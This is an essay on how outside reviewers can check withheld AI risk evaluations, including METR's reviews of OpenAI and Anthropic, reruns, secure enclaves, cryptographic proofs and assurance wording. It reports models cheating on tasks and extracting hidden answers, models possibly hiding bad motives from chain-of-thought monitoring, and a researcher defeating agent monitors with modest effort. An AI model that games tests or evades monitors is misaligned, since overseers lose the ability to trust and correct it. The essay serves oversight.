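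To check whether the developer set the 60% threshold before it had the score, the reviewer compares dates. The file that states the threshold should be older than the first transcript, and its edit history should show no later change. Somebody can also change the threshold in effect, while keeping the same number, by redefining what counts as a correct answer after seeing early results. METR (2025) would ideally like developers to publish thresholds and not adjust them for each new model. As a compromise, developers could show updated thresholds to outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them.

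The reviewer should then take her list of unresolved questions to the staff and interview them separately, before they have read the company's written answers. The most common problem is an official account that makes events look more orderly than they were, which she can detect when two people describe the same decision differently.

Finally, the reviewer writes down what she couldn't check. Her typical mistake here is to turn "the engineer told me there were no other runs" into "there were no other runs". To catch this, she should look through her draft for statements of fact with no record behind them, and mark what she saw herself and what she only heard.

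### The review of OpenAI's fine-tuning method

OpenAI's 2025 methodology review for gpt-oss shows what a short, narrow desk review can accomplish. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model to reach "High" capability, the level at which its safety policy says a model could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological threat. It asked METR and other outsiders to assess its method for testing this, and accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR received a draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, another OpenAI model, after similar retraining. METR therefore judged the method before it could see the results for gpt-oss.

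METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, but METR's table shows eight. OpenAI's model card explains why the company declined three recommendations from its outside reviewers. METR alone made more than three that OpenAI did not adopt, although the card may have merged some.

An earlier version of ProtocolQA had made models look more capable than they were, so OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added training material in which o3 had planted errors in laboratory procedures, and it reported refusals separately from wrong answers, which the developer in the laboratory test did not do. The retrained gpt-oss was still worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures.

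METR considered five of its urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth only partly addressed. In the sixth, METR had asked what results would lead OpenAI to class a model as High. The answer mattered because o3 was close to the threshold and had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. OpenAI replied that it decided through "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR could report OpenAI's claim that it had set the thresholds in advance, but could not check it.

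METR was also not asked to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI's hypothetical one, who could spend millions of dollars on computing, or to say whether OpenAI should release the model.

### METR's pilot review of Anthropic

Anthropic has asked METR to review several of its risk assessments. The first concerned *sabotage risk*, the danger that something a model does on its own will contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. These assessments cover much more than one test, but they depend on unpublished evidence, so a reviewer reads them much as they would read a withheld protocol.

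METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) ran from 20 August to 28 October and covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR read the full and redacted versions of the report, a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, sample data from alignment tests, and internal evidence about the model's autonomy. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous capability. METR then asked for more detail in five areas.

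The most useful of those requests concerned the model's chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and anyone who monitors its chain of thought will be falsely reassured. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

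METR also wanted to compare the written answers with what employees believed. Anthropic allowed it to arrange private interviews with staff who had not seen the answers, but METR conducted only one before publishing. It found no substantial inconsistency in that interview, though this is weak evidence because one employee knows only part of what a company does.

METR agreed that the risk from both models was low. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR pointed out that hiding a bad motive may not be a complex task. Training could make the model unlikely to mention the motive out of habit, and the alignment tests might then miss it. METR judged this unlikely for a model as limited as Opus 4.

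An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version lists 12, three of them significant. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues, and METR had added a few. METR classed none as critical, meaning likely to change the report's conclusion.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic sent METR its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, including five passages it planned to redact. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR shared a draft of its review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report by 3 March, and METR reviewed it again.

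METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it had two major disagreements about the evidence. First, Anthropic's alignment tests relied heavily on artificial scenarios that a model might recognise as tests, and Anthropic had not closely studied how often that happened or what difference it made. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in more than 10% of runs on one set of long software tasks.

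Second, METR saw little evidence that put an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, and reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the fuller account in Anthropic's system card, three of the 16 had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

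In private answers to METR, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 would probably do worse at it than the report said. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at sabotage but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic also disclosed that its scan for training tasks that rewarded a model for seeking power had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that people had since given those a basic check. METR then downgraded its concern about the scan from significant to minor.

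The second version of METR's review dropped two significant issues and six minor ones because Anthropic had revised its report. One dropped objection was that the report traced misalignment mostly to reinforcement learning, when other stages of training could also cause it. Both major disagreements remained. METR was still "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from its tests.

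METR (2026) recommends reading the February version of its review, which assesses the report as Anthropic first submitted it. This is a sensible default because the February version is a better guide to the quality of Anthropic's work without outside correction, though the March version shows how Anthropic responds to criticism.

### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and relied mainly on the same survey of 16 employees. METR began its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) on 6 March. METR had based its criticism of the survey in the sabotage review on Anthropic's published account, but this time it had the list of questions.

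The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 49%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low. Employees read in the survey's introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level. The key question came under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought the introduction and the heading might both nudge employees towards reassuring answers.

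Anthropic also told METR that one of the five employees it had contacted again had never directly answered the question. Anthropic's report had counted that person among those who believed the model fell short. An accurate summary would have listed fifteen answers below 50% and one missing answer.

METR had two objections to the argument itself. First, AI could speed up research enormously without automating all of it, for instance if models ran every experiment while people chose the direction. Second, Anthropic had treated automation of AI research as an early warning for other sciences without explaining why it would come first.

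METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it called the report's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Someone reviewing a withheld test before a model's release would have no evidence from public use.

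When METR published in May, it expected Anthropic to correct the survey count and to mention that the question had assumed only "modest" improvements to the software around the model. Because it expected these changes, METR removed one significant and one minor issue from an updated review. METR (2026) again directs readers to the original.

### Four developers in one assessment

On 19 May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assesses the risk of AI agents inside a company starting to operate without its permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, describes METR's access to each company's models and to non-public information about their capabilities, alignment and controls. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. According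 to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's summary, the public report considers whether agents have the means, motive and opportunity to do harm.

In its earlier reviews of Anthropic, METR assessed an argument that Anthropic had written. This time METR made the argument itself, so no company could steer it towards the claims that were easiest to defend. A reviewer who has seen four companies' methods is also more likely to notice if one of them skips a check that the other three carry out.

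METR combined reading with practical tests, including an attempt to defeat Anthropic's agent monitoring. METR (2026) reports that a researcher playing a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the plan almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find defeating the monitors very hard. A desk review of the monitors' documentation might have raised the suspicion that they could be defeated, but it could not have measured the effort required.

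### What a desk review cannot detect

No step of a desk review would detect a careful forgery. For example, the developer could run the 48 questions on an older, weaker version of its model and relabel the transcripts. The transcripts would contain plausible mistakes, because a real model made them, and the reviewer's hand grading would match the official score. Cruder fabrications can be detected, as in Gujarat, where pollution auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit.

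Sending the reviewer only some of the runs takes much less dishonesty than falsifying transcripts, and is probably more common. The developer may have run the laboratory test twice, with web search and without, and staff may have thought of the first run as a trial and sent only the second. The reviewer would receive 480 transcripts, with no gaps in the numbering to suggest that a run was missing. She could ask for a list of every run on that model, or for the company's records of computing use, which are harder to alter than a folder of transcripts. She could also ask several employees whether there were other runs. But these checks still depend on the developer, which keeps the records and employs the staff.

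The reviewer also can't see the results of experiments that nobody ran. The files may show that staff never retrained the model to stop it refusing, but not what it would have scored if they had. METR and the other gpt-oss reviewers partly got around this by making recommendations while OpenAI still had time to run more experiments, though OpenAI ran them itself.

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much a desk review depends on the developer's help. Anthropic supplied the corrected answer about training pressure and disclosed the problems with the sabotage experiment, the 4% of failed scans and the missing survey response. That is to its credit, but the reviews therefore provide little evidence of how METR would fare with a developer that wanted to mislead it. Private interviews with staff were the check best suited to catching such a developer, and METR had completed one of them in the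 pilot.

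## Rerunning a withheld evaluation

A developer could relabel an old model's transcripts and fool a reviewer who only read them, but it would have far more trouble fooling one who ran the test herself and got a different score.

What a reviewer learns from a rerun depends on how much of the evaluation she changes. She can rescore the answers the developer saved, run the same code on the same model, try her own elicitation methods, or write new questions to the same specification. Each option usually takes more work than the one before it and can reveal faults that the earlier ones miss.

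In an invented example, a developer gives its model 200 small hacking tasks and sets a threshold of 40%. The model solves 62, or 31%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions, runs from about 25% to 38%, so even the top of the range is under the threshold. The developer announces that the model's hacking ability is below 40%.

### Rescoring the saved transcripts

The easiest option is for the reviewer to regrade the saved transcripts using the scoring rules. This requires no access to the model. She can find correct answers that the grading program rejected, refusals that it counted as failures, and successes that came from cheating.

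Rescoring the same runs can change a result more than twentyfold. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. In one task, the model cheated by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

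Agents' transcripts can be very long, so a reviewer may have to read a sample. Suppose the developer scored a fraction *p* of the transcripts wrongly. The chance that a randomly chosen transcript has the right score is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them all do is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. If the reviewer wants to find at least one error with confidence *c*, she needs that chance to be no more than 1 − *c*, which gives

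n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

If 5% of the scores are wrong, a reviewer needs to check 32 randomly chosen transcripts for an 80% chance of finding at least one wrong score, and 59 for a 95% chance. If only 1% are wrong, she needs to check 299 for a 95% chance.

The formula assumes a very large pool, but the developer in the example has only 200 transcripts. If two of the 200 scores are wrong, the reviewer needs to read 155 transcripts chosen at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and reading all 200 would take little more work. The formula also assumes that she recognises every error she reads. If she notices only four in five, she needs 74 transcripts instead of 59 for the same chance of finding an error when 5% of scores are wrong.

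She can save a lot of time by looking only for errors that could raise the model's score to 40%. That score requires 80 solved tasks, 18 more than the developer counted, so at least 18 of the 138 tasks marked as failures would have to be marked wrongly. At that error rate of 13%, she would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error in 22 transcripts drawn at random from the failures. If she finds one, she should regrade all 138, since she can't tell from one error how many there are.

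Even perfect rescoring has the blind spots of any desk review, because she still depends on the developer's files.

### Running the same test again

The reviewer needs the developer's code, settings, and the exact version of the model to repeat the test. Developers replace models often, so the agreement should require the developer to keep a copy of that version until the review is over. The main costs are computing and the engineering time it takes to get someone else's software working.

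A repeat run can expose a developer who relabelled transcripts from a weaker model, because the real model should score higher. It can also expose selective reporting. If the developer ran the test five times and published the lowest score, a sixth run will probably score higher. A repeat run can also catch accidents, such as a server crash during the original run that made some tasks impossible to solve.

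The reviewer and the developer should agree beforehand how large a difference would count as a failure to reproduce the score. If each task independently had a 31% chance of success, two runs would differ by more than nine percentage points by chance alone about one time in twenty. Real runs usually differ by less, because a model tends to solve the same tasks each time. Without an agreed limit, the developer can dismiss almost any gap as chance, and a hostile reviewer can exaggerate a small one.

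In the example, the reviewer gets 31% again. This is good evidence that the developer reported its score honestly. But she used the same prompts, the same time limits and the same grading program, so any fault in those would have affected both runs equally.

### Changing the elicitation

The reviewer reads the transcripts and notices that many attempts ended when the model ran out of steps or lost track of what it had already tried. She allows more steps and uses a harness with *compaction*, which condenses earlier work so that the model retains the important parts during a long task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better with compaction on OpenAI's own simulated cyberattacks. In the example, the model now solves 88 of the 200 tasks, or 44%, with a 95% interval of about 37% to 51%.

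The reviewer confirmed the developer's score but not its claim that the model's ability is below 40%, because the same model solved more than 40% of the same tasks in the reviewer's test. Of the four kinds of claim a reviewer might check, the procedure and accuracy claims hold, but the safety claim does not.

She can conclude that the evidence no longer rules out a dangerous level of ability, but not that the model's ability is definitely above 40%. The 200 tasks are a sample of the hacking a model might do, and the new interval includes values on both sides of the threshold.

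The two intervals overlap slightly, but the developer would be wrong to argue from this that the improvement could be luck. Both runs used the same tasks, so the reviewer can compare the results task by task. Suppose 30 tasks went from failure to success and four went the other way. If luck were the only cause, the changes should split about evenly, and a split this lopsided would happen less than once in 100,000 tries.

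A better objection is that she tuned her setup on the same tasks she used for the score. She can avoid this by tuning on separate tasks, as the measurement network's guide advises.

The developer could also object, sometimes correctly, that no real attacker would go to so much trouble. OpenAI warns that testers who allow too large a budget can overstate a danger, and suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. The objection fails if the extra successes cost $20 each, but if they cost $200,000 each, the reviewer should say so and let readers decide whether the attackers they worry about have that much money.

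If a reviewer reruns the evaluation and gets a higher score by realistic means, that refutes a claim that the model lacks the ability. Failing to raise the score supports the claim only weakly, because the reviewer may be worse at elicitation than the developer's staff. She also needs a good deal of help from them. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a set-up guide for OpenAI's coding harness, the model's raw chain of thought, and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that outside testers' own set-ups have sometimes let models act beyond the intended boundaries of a test, so a reviewer who builds her own also has to contain the model.

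### Writing new questions

So far the reviewer has used the developer's 200 tasks. These are secret from the public, but the developer wrote them and has known them all along.

In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) acted as a dishonest developer who knows the audit questions in advance and designs the training data around them. Their model scored over 99% on the audit questions and under 30% on fresh ones of the same kind. Standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data didn't reveal the manipulation. Six of the nine published auditing schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable.

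In that experiment the developer wanted a high score. A developer testing for dangerous abilities would prefer a low one, and the same method would presumably work in reverse, producing a model that fails the 200 tasks but can still do others like them. This could also happen by accident, for instance if the developer trained the model to refuse requests that resembled its own test.

New questions would expose this, as long as the developer freezes the model before anyone outside the review team sees them. Luck and colleagues recommend freezing the model first, and warn against reusing questions once the developer has learned a substantial part of them. The reviewer therefore needs the developer's specification, which sets out what a task covers and how hard it should be, and has to write her tasks without showing them to the developer.

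Writing new tasks is the most expensive kind of rerun. If a specialist takes half a day to write and check each task, 200 tasks take 100 working days. Writing fewer saves money but gives a less precise score. If the model solved 22 of 50 new tasks, the score would again be 44%, but the confidence interval would run from about 31% to 58%. The new tasks might also be easier or harder than the old ones. One way to check is to give both sets to an older public model and compare its scores.

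### Secret questions and a secret model

Once the reviewer has written her own questions, both she and the developer have something to protect. If she sends the questions to the developer's servers, the developer can read them, and they may end up in the next model's training data. If the developer gives her a copy of the model, she could leak or lose it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models in the tens of millions of dollars, and notes that governments also see the security of these models as a national concern.

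The usual safeguard is a contract that forbids the developer from keeping a record of the questions, but it relies on the developer's word. Three stronger options are trusted hardware, cryptographic proofs and a neutral host.

Hiding a developer's own questions from it is pointless, but hardware or a proof can still give outsiders evidence of which model produced the answers.

### Trusted hardware

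The secure enclave that Google DeepMind used for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite relies on a secret number that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip hides its memory even from the computer's owner. It also computes and signs a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. Each side compares the signed hash with the one it expects before uploading anything, and the test runs only after both have approved the code.

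Approval is difficult if the code contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose that each side black out the sensitive parts, while the enclave checks that the hidden code uses only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The other side then knows the hidden code can't leak its material, even without reading that code.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the software, describes an earlier trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the British AI Safety Institute. That trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret at stake. The Gemini pilot, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, did protect real secrets. One of the two evaluators, the research institute AVERI, used questions that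 no model had ever processed. The other, Singapore's AI safety institute, used a private set of questions about harmful content in Singapore.

An enclave can show that particular software ran on a genuine chip and produced the result, but not that the questions were good, that anybody tried hard to elicit the model's capabilities, or that customers get the same model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a remedy for the last problem. The auditors publish the signed result in a public registry, and users can check whether the system they are talking to is the one that passed. The prototype used Llama 3.1, a model anyone can download.

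Enclaves reduce the need for trust without removing it. Users have to assume that the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company won't work together against them. In the Gemini pilot, Google was both the developer and the cloud company, and a Google service verified the signed fingerprints. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in the company. They also say that some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary and that AVERI could not inspect it, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted.

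Physical access is another weakness. Researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted the keys that protect Intel and AMD enclaves. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker with those keys could also run AI software without the protection that Nvidia's chips are supposed to provide. The people who run the data centre are best placed to mount such an attack, so a reviewer would be safer if the enclave were in a data centre that belongs to neither party.

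Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%. The overhead is higher when a reviewer wants to look inside the model. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report an overhead of 33% to 38% when the Brussels think tank Pour Demain examined the internal workings of a model with about 744 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Their company sells enclave hosting, though a figure this high is unlikely to help its sales. They attribute most of the extra overhead to inspection tools that were not designed for enclaves.

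Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now settling legal agreements and reviewing code rather than computing, which they had also observed in the 2024 trial. Model size is another obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single Nvidia chip, but the largest models need many chips connected by encrypted links, and Trask and colleagues have not yet tried this.

### Cryptographic proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers used in it. Here the calculation is the test and the secret numbers are the model's parameters.

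South, Camuto and colleagues built a scheme, described in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), in which the developer publishes a fingerprint of its model and runs the test in the ordinary way. For each answer, the developer then computes a proof that the answer came from a model with that fingerprint. Anyone can check the proofs without seeing the model. A customer who later suspects that the developer has switched models can demand a proof for a particular answer, which the developer can't produce with a different model.

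The scheme keeps the model's parameters private but reveals its general design, and the questions are public. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that also hides the data but still reveals the design. A developer could use a similar method to publish a proof of its 31% result, with fingerprints of the model and the 200 tasks. A reviewer who had read the tasks could then confirm that their fingerprint matched the published one.

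Unlike an enclave, a proof doesn't require readers to trust the chip's manufacturer or the cloud company, but it covers only the calculation. The score will be wrong, despite a valid proof, if the grading program rejects good answers or the developer allows the model too few steps. The audit that Luck and colleagues defeated was also mathematically sound, but it failed because the developer had known the questions.

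Until recently, proofs for language models were impractically slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds for each token generated by the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. If each of the 200 hacking tasks took 5,000 tokens, proving all one million tokens would take about 84 years. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token for a model with 32 billion parameters. At that rate, a million tokens would take four to seven hours.

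Part of the gain comes from a faster chip, and *Sable* doesn't yet hide the model. According to the same paper, a rival system called FlashProve does hide the model, and it proves a much larger one at a similar speed per parameter, but with a context of at most about a thousand tokens. Agents work with far more than that. The British institute's simulated cyberattack allowed up to 100 million tokens. At *Sable*'s speed, proving a single attempt of that length by a fairly small model would take 18 to 28 days.

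*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation. The developer commits to a record of the whole calculation, then reveals only the parts along one path through the network. The client can check these parts in about 12 milliseconds, but each check shows the client a small piece of the model.

For now, a proof is practical for a test with short answers on a modestly sized model. A reviewer of a long agent test would do better with an enclave.

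### A neutral host and cascad

The third option is an organisation that both sides trust. It takes the model and the questions, runs the test, and releases only the score. Readers have to trust the host, because they get no mathematical guarantee that the score is right. But unlike a sealed system, the host's staff can read the transcripts, notice, for example, that the model refused a quarter of the questions, and try again with a different prompt.

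Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that third parties acceptable to both sides are hard to find and often too expensive. Developers are also reluctant to hand over their best models. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of such a model so that a benchmark could stay secret.

In France, a neutral agency handles a similar problem. Economists and other social scientists often use confidential records about people and companies, which they may not share with journal referees. *Certify reproducibility with confidential data* (2019) proposed that a specialised agency, accredited by the bodies that produce the data, should check the results instead. The agency is cascad, the Certification Agency for Scientific Code and Data, a non-profit. Its funders include the national research centre CNRS, the business school HEC Paris and the University of Orléans,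 according to the *call for projects* from CASD, the secure service through which researchers access the records.

The author sends cascad the draft paper, the code that produces every table and figure, instructions for using it, and either the data or an explanation of how to get access. Staff first check that the package is complete. For data held at CASD, cascad needs permission from the body that controls access, usually the French committee on statistical secrecy. A certifier then runs the author's code on the original data, in a secure environment separate from the one the author used, and compares the output with the paper. CASD reports more than 30 certifications since the pilot.

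A cascad certificate corresponds to running the same test again. According to CASD's *Reproducibility Certification*, the aim is to test whether the code and data produce the published tables and figures. The certificate doesn't cover whether the author chose a sensible method. The developer in the invented example would rightly have earned a certificate for its 31%.

Two features of cascad would be hard to reproduce in AI. Its certifier can look for an exact match because ordinary statistical code generally gives the same numbers every time, whereas a model's score varies from run to run. More importantly, the bodies that produced the French records, not the researcher, decide who may see them, and they have nothing to gain from a particular paper being right. By contrast, an AI developer owns the model, the questions and the result, and decides who may check them.

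A developer could give up some of that control voluntarily. On the day it publishes a score, it could deposit the test, the code and the exact version of the model, encrypted if necessary, with a custodian like CASD, and agree in advance which reviewers the custodian may admit. It could not then refuse a reviewer because an earlier one had been critical, or say that it no longer had the model.

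## Wording the attestation: limited and reasonable assurance

After examining the 200 hacking tasks, the reviewer might write "In our opinion, the developer reported the score accurately", or "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the score is wrong". To an accountant, the first sentence claims a good deal more work and confidence than the second, though many readers would think they mean the same thing.

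The distinction between limited and reasonable assurance comes from *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for accountants from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The standard also lists what makes criteria suitable.

### The two levels

Both levels concern the chance that a reviewer signs a clean conclusion about a claim that is *materially* wrong, or wrong enough to change what a reader decides. In the hacking test, the model solved 62 tasks, or 31%, against a threshold of 40%. An error that hid 18 successes would be material, because the correct score would reach the threshold.

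For *reasonable assurance*, the reviewer does enough work to make her chance of being wrong acceptably low, and gives a positive opinion that begins "in our opinion". For *limited assurance*, she does less work, accepts a greater chance of being wrong, and states only whether anything she saw makes her believe the claim is materially wrong.

For reasonable assurance, the reviewer has to assess each way the score could be wrong and design a check for it. She also has to examine the developer's internal controls, such as who can edit the transcripts and whether a second person approves changes to the grading program, and can't rely only on staff's word that those controls exist. For limited assurance, she can concentrate on the areas where an error is likely, look at fewer transcripts, and rely more on staff's answers.

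The IAASB requires a limited review to raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". A reviewer who notices something suspicious must also keep checking until she can decide whether the claim is materially wrong. If she sees that a server crash cut some attempts short and doesn't pursue it, she can't honestly sign a statement that nothing has come to her attention.

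Limited assurance ranges from just above the minimum to just below reasonable assurance. A reviewer who spent an afternoon on ten transcripts and one who spent a fortnight on 150 could sign the same conclusion. The IAASB therefore requires a limited assurance report to summarise the work done and to state that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance review would have given. When a protocol is withheld, readers can often learn more from the summary than from the conclusion.

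Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because reviewers test samples, use judgement, and mostly work with evidence that is persuasive rather than conclusive. In the hacking test, the reviewer who reran the tasks still depended on the developer to give her the right version of the model.

### Findings without a conclusion, and conclusions with exceptions

In an *agreed-upon procedures* engagement, the reviewer carries out steps that she and the developer agreed on in advance, and reports what she found without drawing a conclusion. For the hacking test, she might write: "We ran the 200 tasks once with the developer's settings. The model solved 62. We compared 59 transcripts with the scoring rules and found no differences." The IAASB does not count this as assurance.

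Reports on agreed-upon procedures are precise and leave little to argue about, so they suit a simple rerun. The certificates that cascad issues for economists' code are similar. But readers have to draw their own conclusions, and those who can't see the protocol may not know whether the reviewer took the right steps. A reviewer giving assurance is responsible for choosing the checks and adding more if something looks odd. Under agreed-upon procedures, a developer could propose only steps that it expects to reveal no problems.

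A reviewer who gives assurance but can't sign a clean conclusion has three alternatives. In a *qualified* conclusion, she accepts the claim "except for" a stated problem. Suppose the developer had lost the transcripts of 30 tasks that it marked as failures. Eighteen of those tasks could have been successes, but the problem is confined to the 30, so she could qualify her conclusion and describe the gap. In an *adverse* conclusion, she states that the claim is wrong, and too extensively for an exception to be enough. She would need one if half the transcripts had come from an older model. In a *disclaimer*, she declines to conclude anything because she lacks the evidence, for example because the developer refused to show her any transcripts. She can also withdraw, but then the public may never learn that there was a review.

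Limited assurance means that the reviewer has completed a lighter set of checks. A developer misuses the term if it refuses to provide evidence and suggests that the reviewer issue a limited report instead. Under both limited and reasonable assurance, if a refusal leaves the reviewer without evidence that could matter, the IAASB requires her to qualify her conclusion, disclaim a conclusion or withdraw.

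### Which claims can bear a positive opinion

A reviewer can give reasonable assurance on a reproduced score because the criteria are exact and she can see the evidence herself. She can usually also give it on the claim that staff followed the protocol, provided the logs are complete and the developer's controls protect them.

Even a score raises questions that accountants rarely face, because a model's answers vary between runs. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, says there is no settled answer to how many outputs make a sufficient sample or how to reconcile ordinary variation between runs with the idea of a material error. For a single test, the reviewer can avoid the problem by agreeing on an acceptable gap in scores beforehand.

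A reviewer can give reasonable assurance on only parts of the validity claim. For example, the reviewer could give a positive opinion that every task uses a type of vulnerability that criminals have exploited in the past five years. But whether such tasks are enough to measure hacking ability would remain a judgement.

A claim that the model *cannot* do something is harder still to attest to, because failing to elicit a capability is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. The reviewer could instead give a positive opinion that the developer tried every elicitation method on a published list, which would cover the developer's effort rather than the model's capability.

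The claim "Catastrophic risk is very low" is the least suited to assurance. It concerns events that have not happened, there is no agreed way to distinguish "very low" from "low", and much of the relevant evidence will be available only after the model is in use.

Accountants do give opinions on company forecasts, which also concern the future. But in the IAASB's example, the opinion is that the forecast "is properly prepared" according to stated criteria, not that the company will meet it. A reviewer could similarly give an opinion that a developer prepared its risk assessment by its published method, considered every threat on an agreed list, and left out no results. That would be useful, though most readers would want to know more.

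Moving to limited assurance doesn't solve the problem of unsuitable criteria, because the IAASB holds that criteria unsuitable for one level of assurance are unsuitable for the other. The negative wording of a limited assurance conclusion would make matters worse. A reviewer who examines less is less likely to find anything, so "nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the model is dangerous" is easiest to sign after a poor review.

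The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of the largest online platforms, including the algorithms that recommend posts, and the European Commission asked for reasonable assurance based on ISAE 3000. According to Brown, the big accounting firms handled questions about procedure well, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. They struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because there were almost no suitable criteria. Brown's company, BABL AI, sells such audits and lobbied for this approach, so he has reason to praise the framework, which makes his admission about the criteria more believable.

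A reviewer's judgement about danger may still be the most useful thing she has to offer. She can publish it with her reasons, clearly separate from the conclusions that carry assurance.

### The wording reviewers have used

METR has mostly stated its judgements about risk in positive form, as a reasonable assurance report does. It ended its 2025 pilot review by saying "we agree with Anthropic" that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. But METR relied largely on Anthropic's documents and its written and spoken answers, which is closer to the work done for limited assurance. An accountant with the same evidence would probably have written that nothing had come to her attention to suggest otherwise.

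METR's sentence is more informative than the accountant's would have been, because METR had a view and explained where it disagreed. But readers may mistake it for an audit opinion. METR's wording also differs slightly from Anthropic's, which called the risk "very low but not negligible". METR may have meant nothing by leaving out "very", but readers of an attestation have little besides its wording to rely on. METR added that it believed the same would hold for other models within the scope of Anthropic's report. An accountant would be unlikely to give assurance about a model she had not examined.

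METR's review of Anthropic's argument about automated research separates the risk itself from the quality of Anthropic's report, two judgements that METR's other reviews tend to run together. The IAASB allows a reviewer to word her conclusion in terms of the thing itself or in terms of a report about it, and METR did both. It agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". In the accountants' vocabulary, the judgement about the risk is positive and the one about the report is adverse. METR put both in a single sentence, so quoting only the first would visibly cut the sentence short. This is the best model among METR's reviews, because readers learn that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not justify METR's agreement.

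Other published work looks like other categories that accountants use. The outside reviewers of OpenAI's gpt-oss method made recommendations but gave no overall conclusion that the public could rely on, which the IAASB would class as consulting. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol produced widely differing estimates and came close to a disclaimer.

One of the claims that Apollo Research will examine at OpenAI is that strong tests "do not elicit subversion". If Apollo reran the tests and found no subversion, it could honestly give a positive opinion on that claim. That opinion would only be about the tests finding nothing, but many readers would take it as a positive opinion about the model. Apollo could prevent this by also stating how likely it thinks its tests were to catch a model that was hiding its behaviour.

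### AI Assurance Levels

In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) instead of the two levels accountants use. Brundage works at the research institute AVERI.

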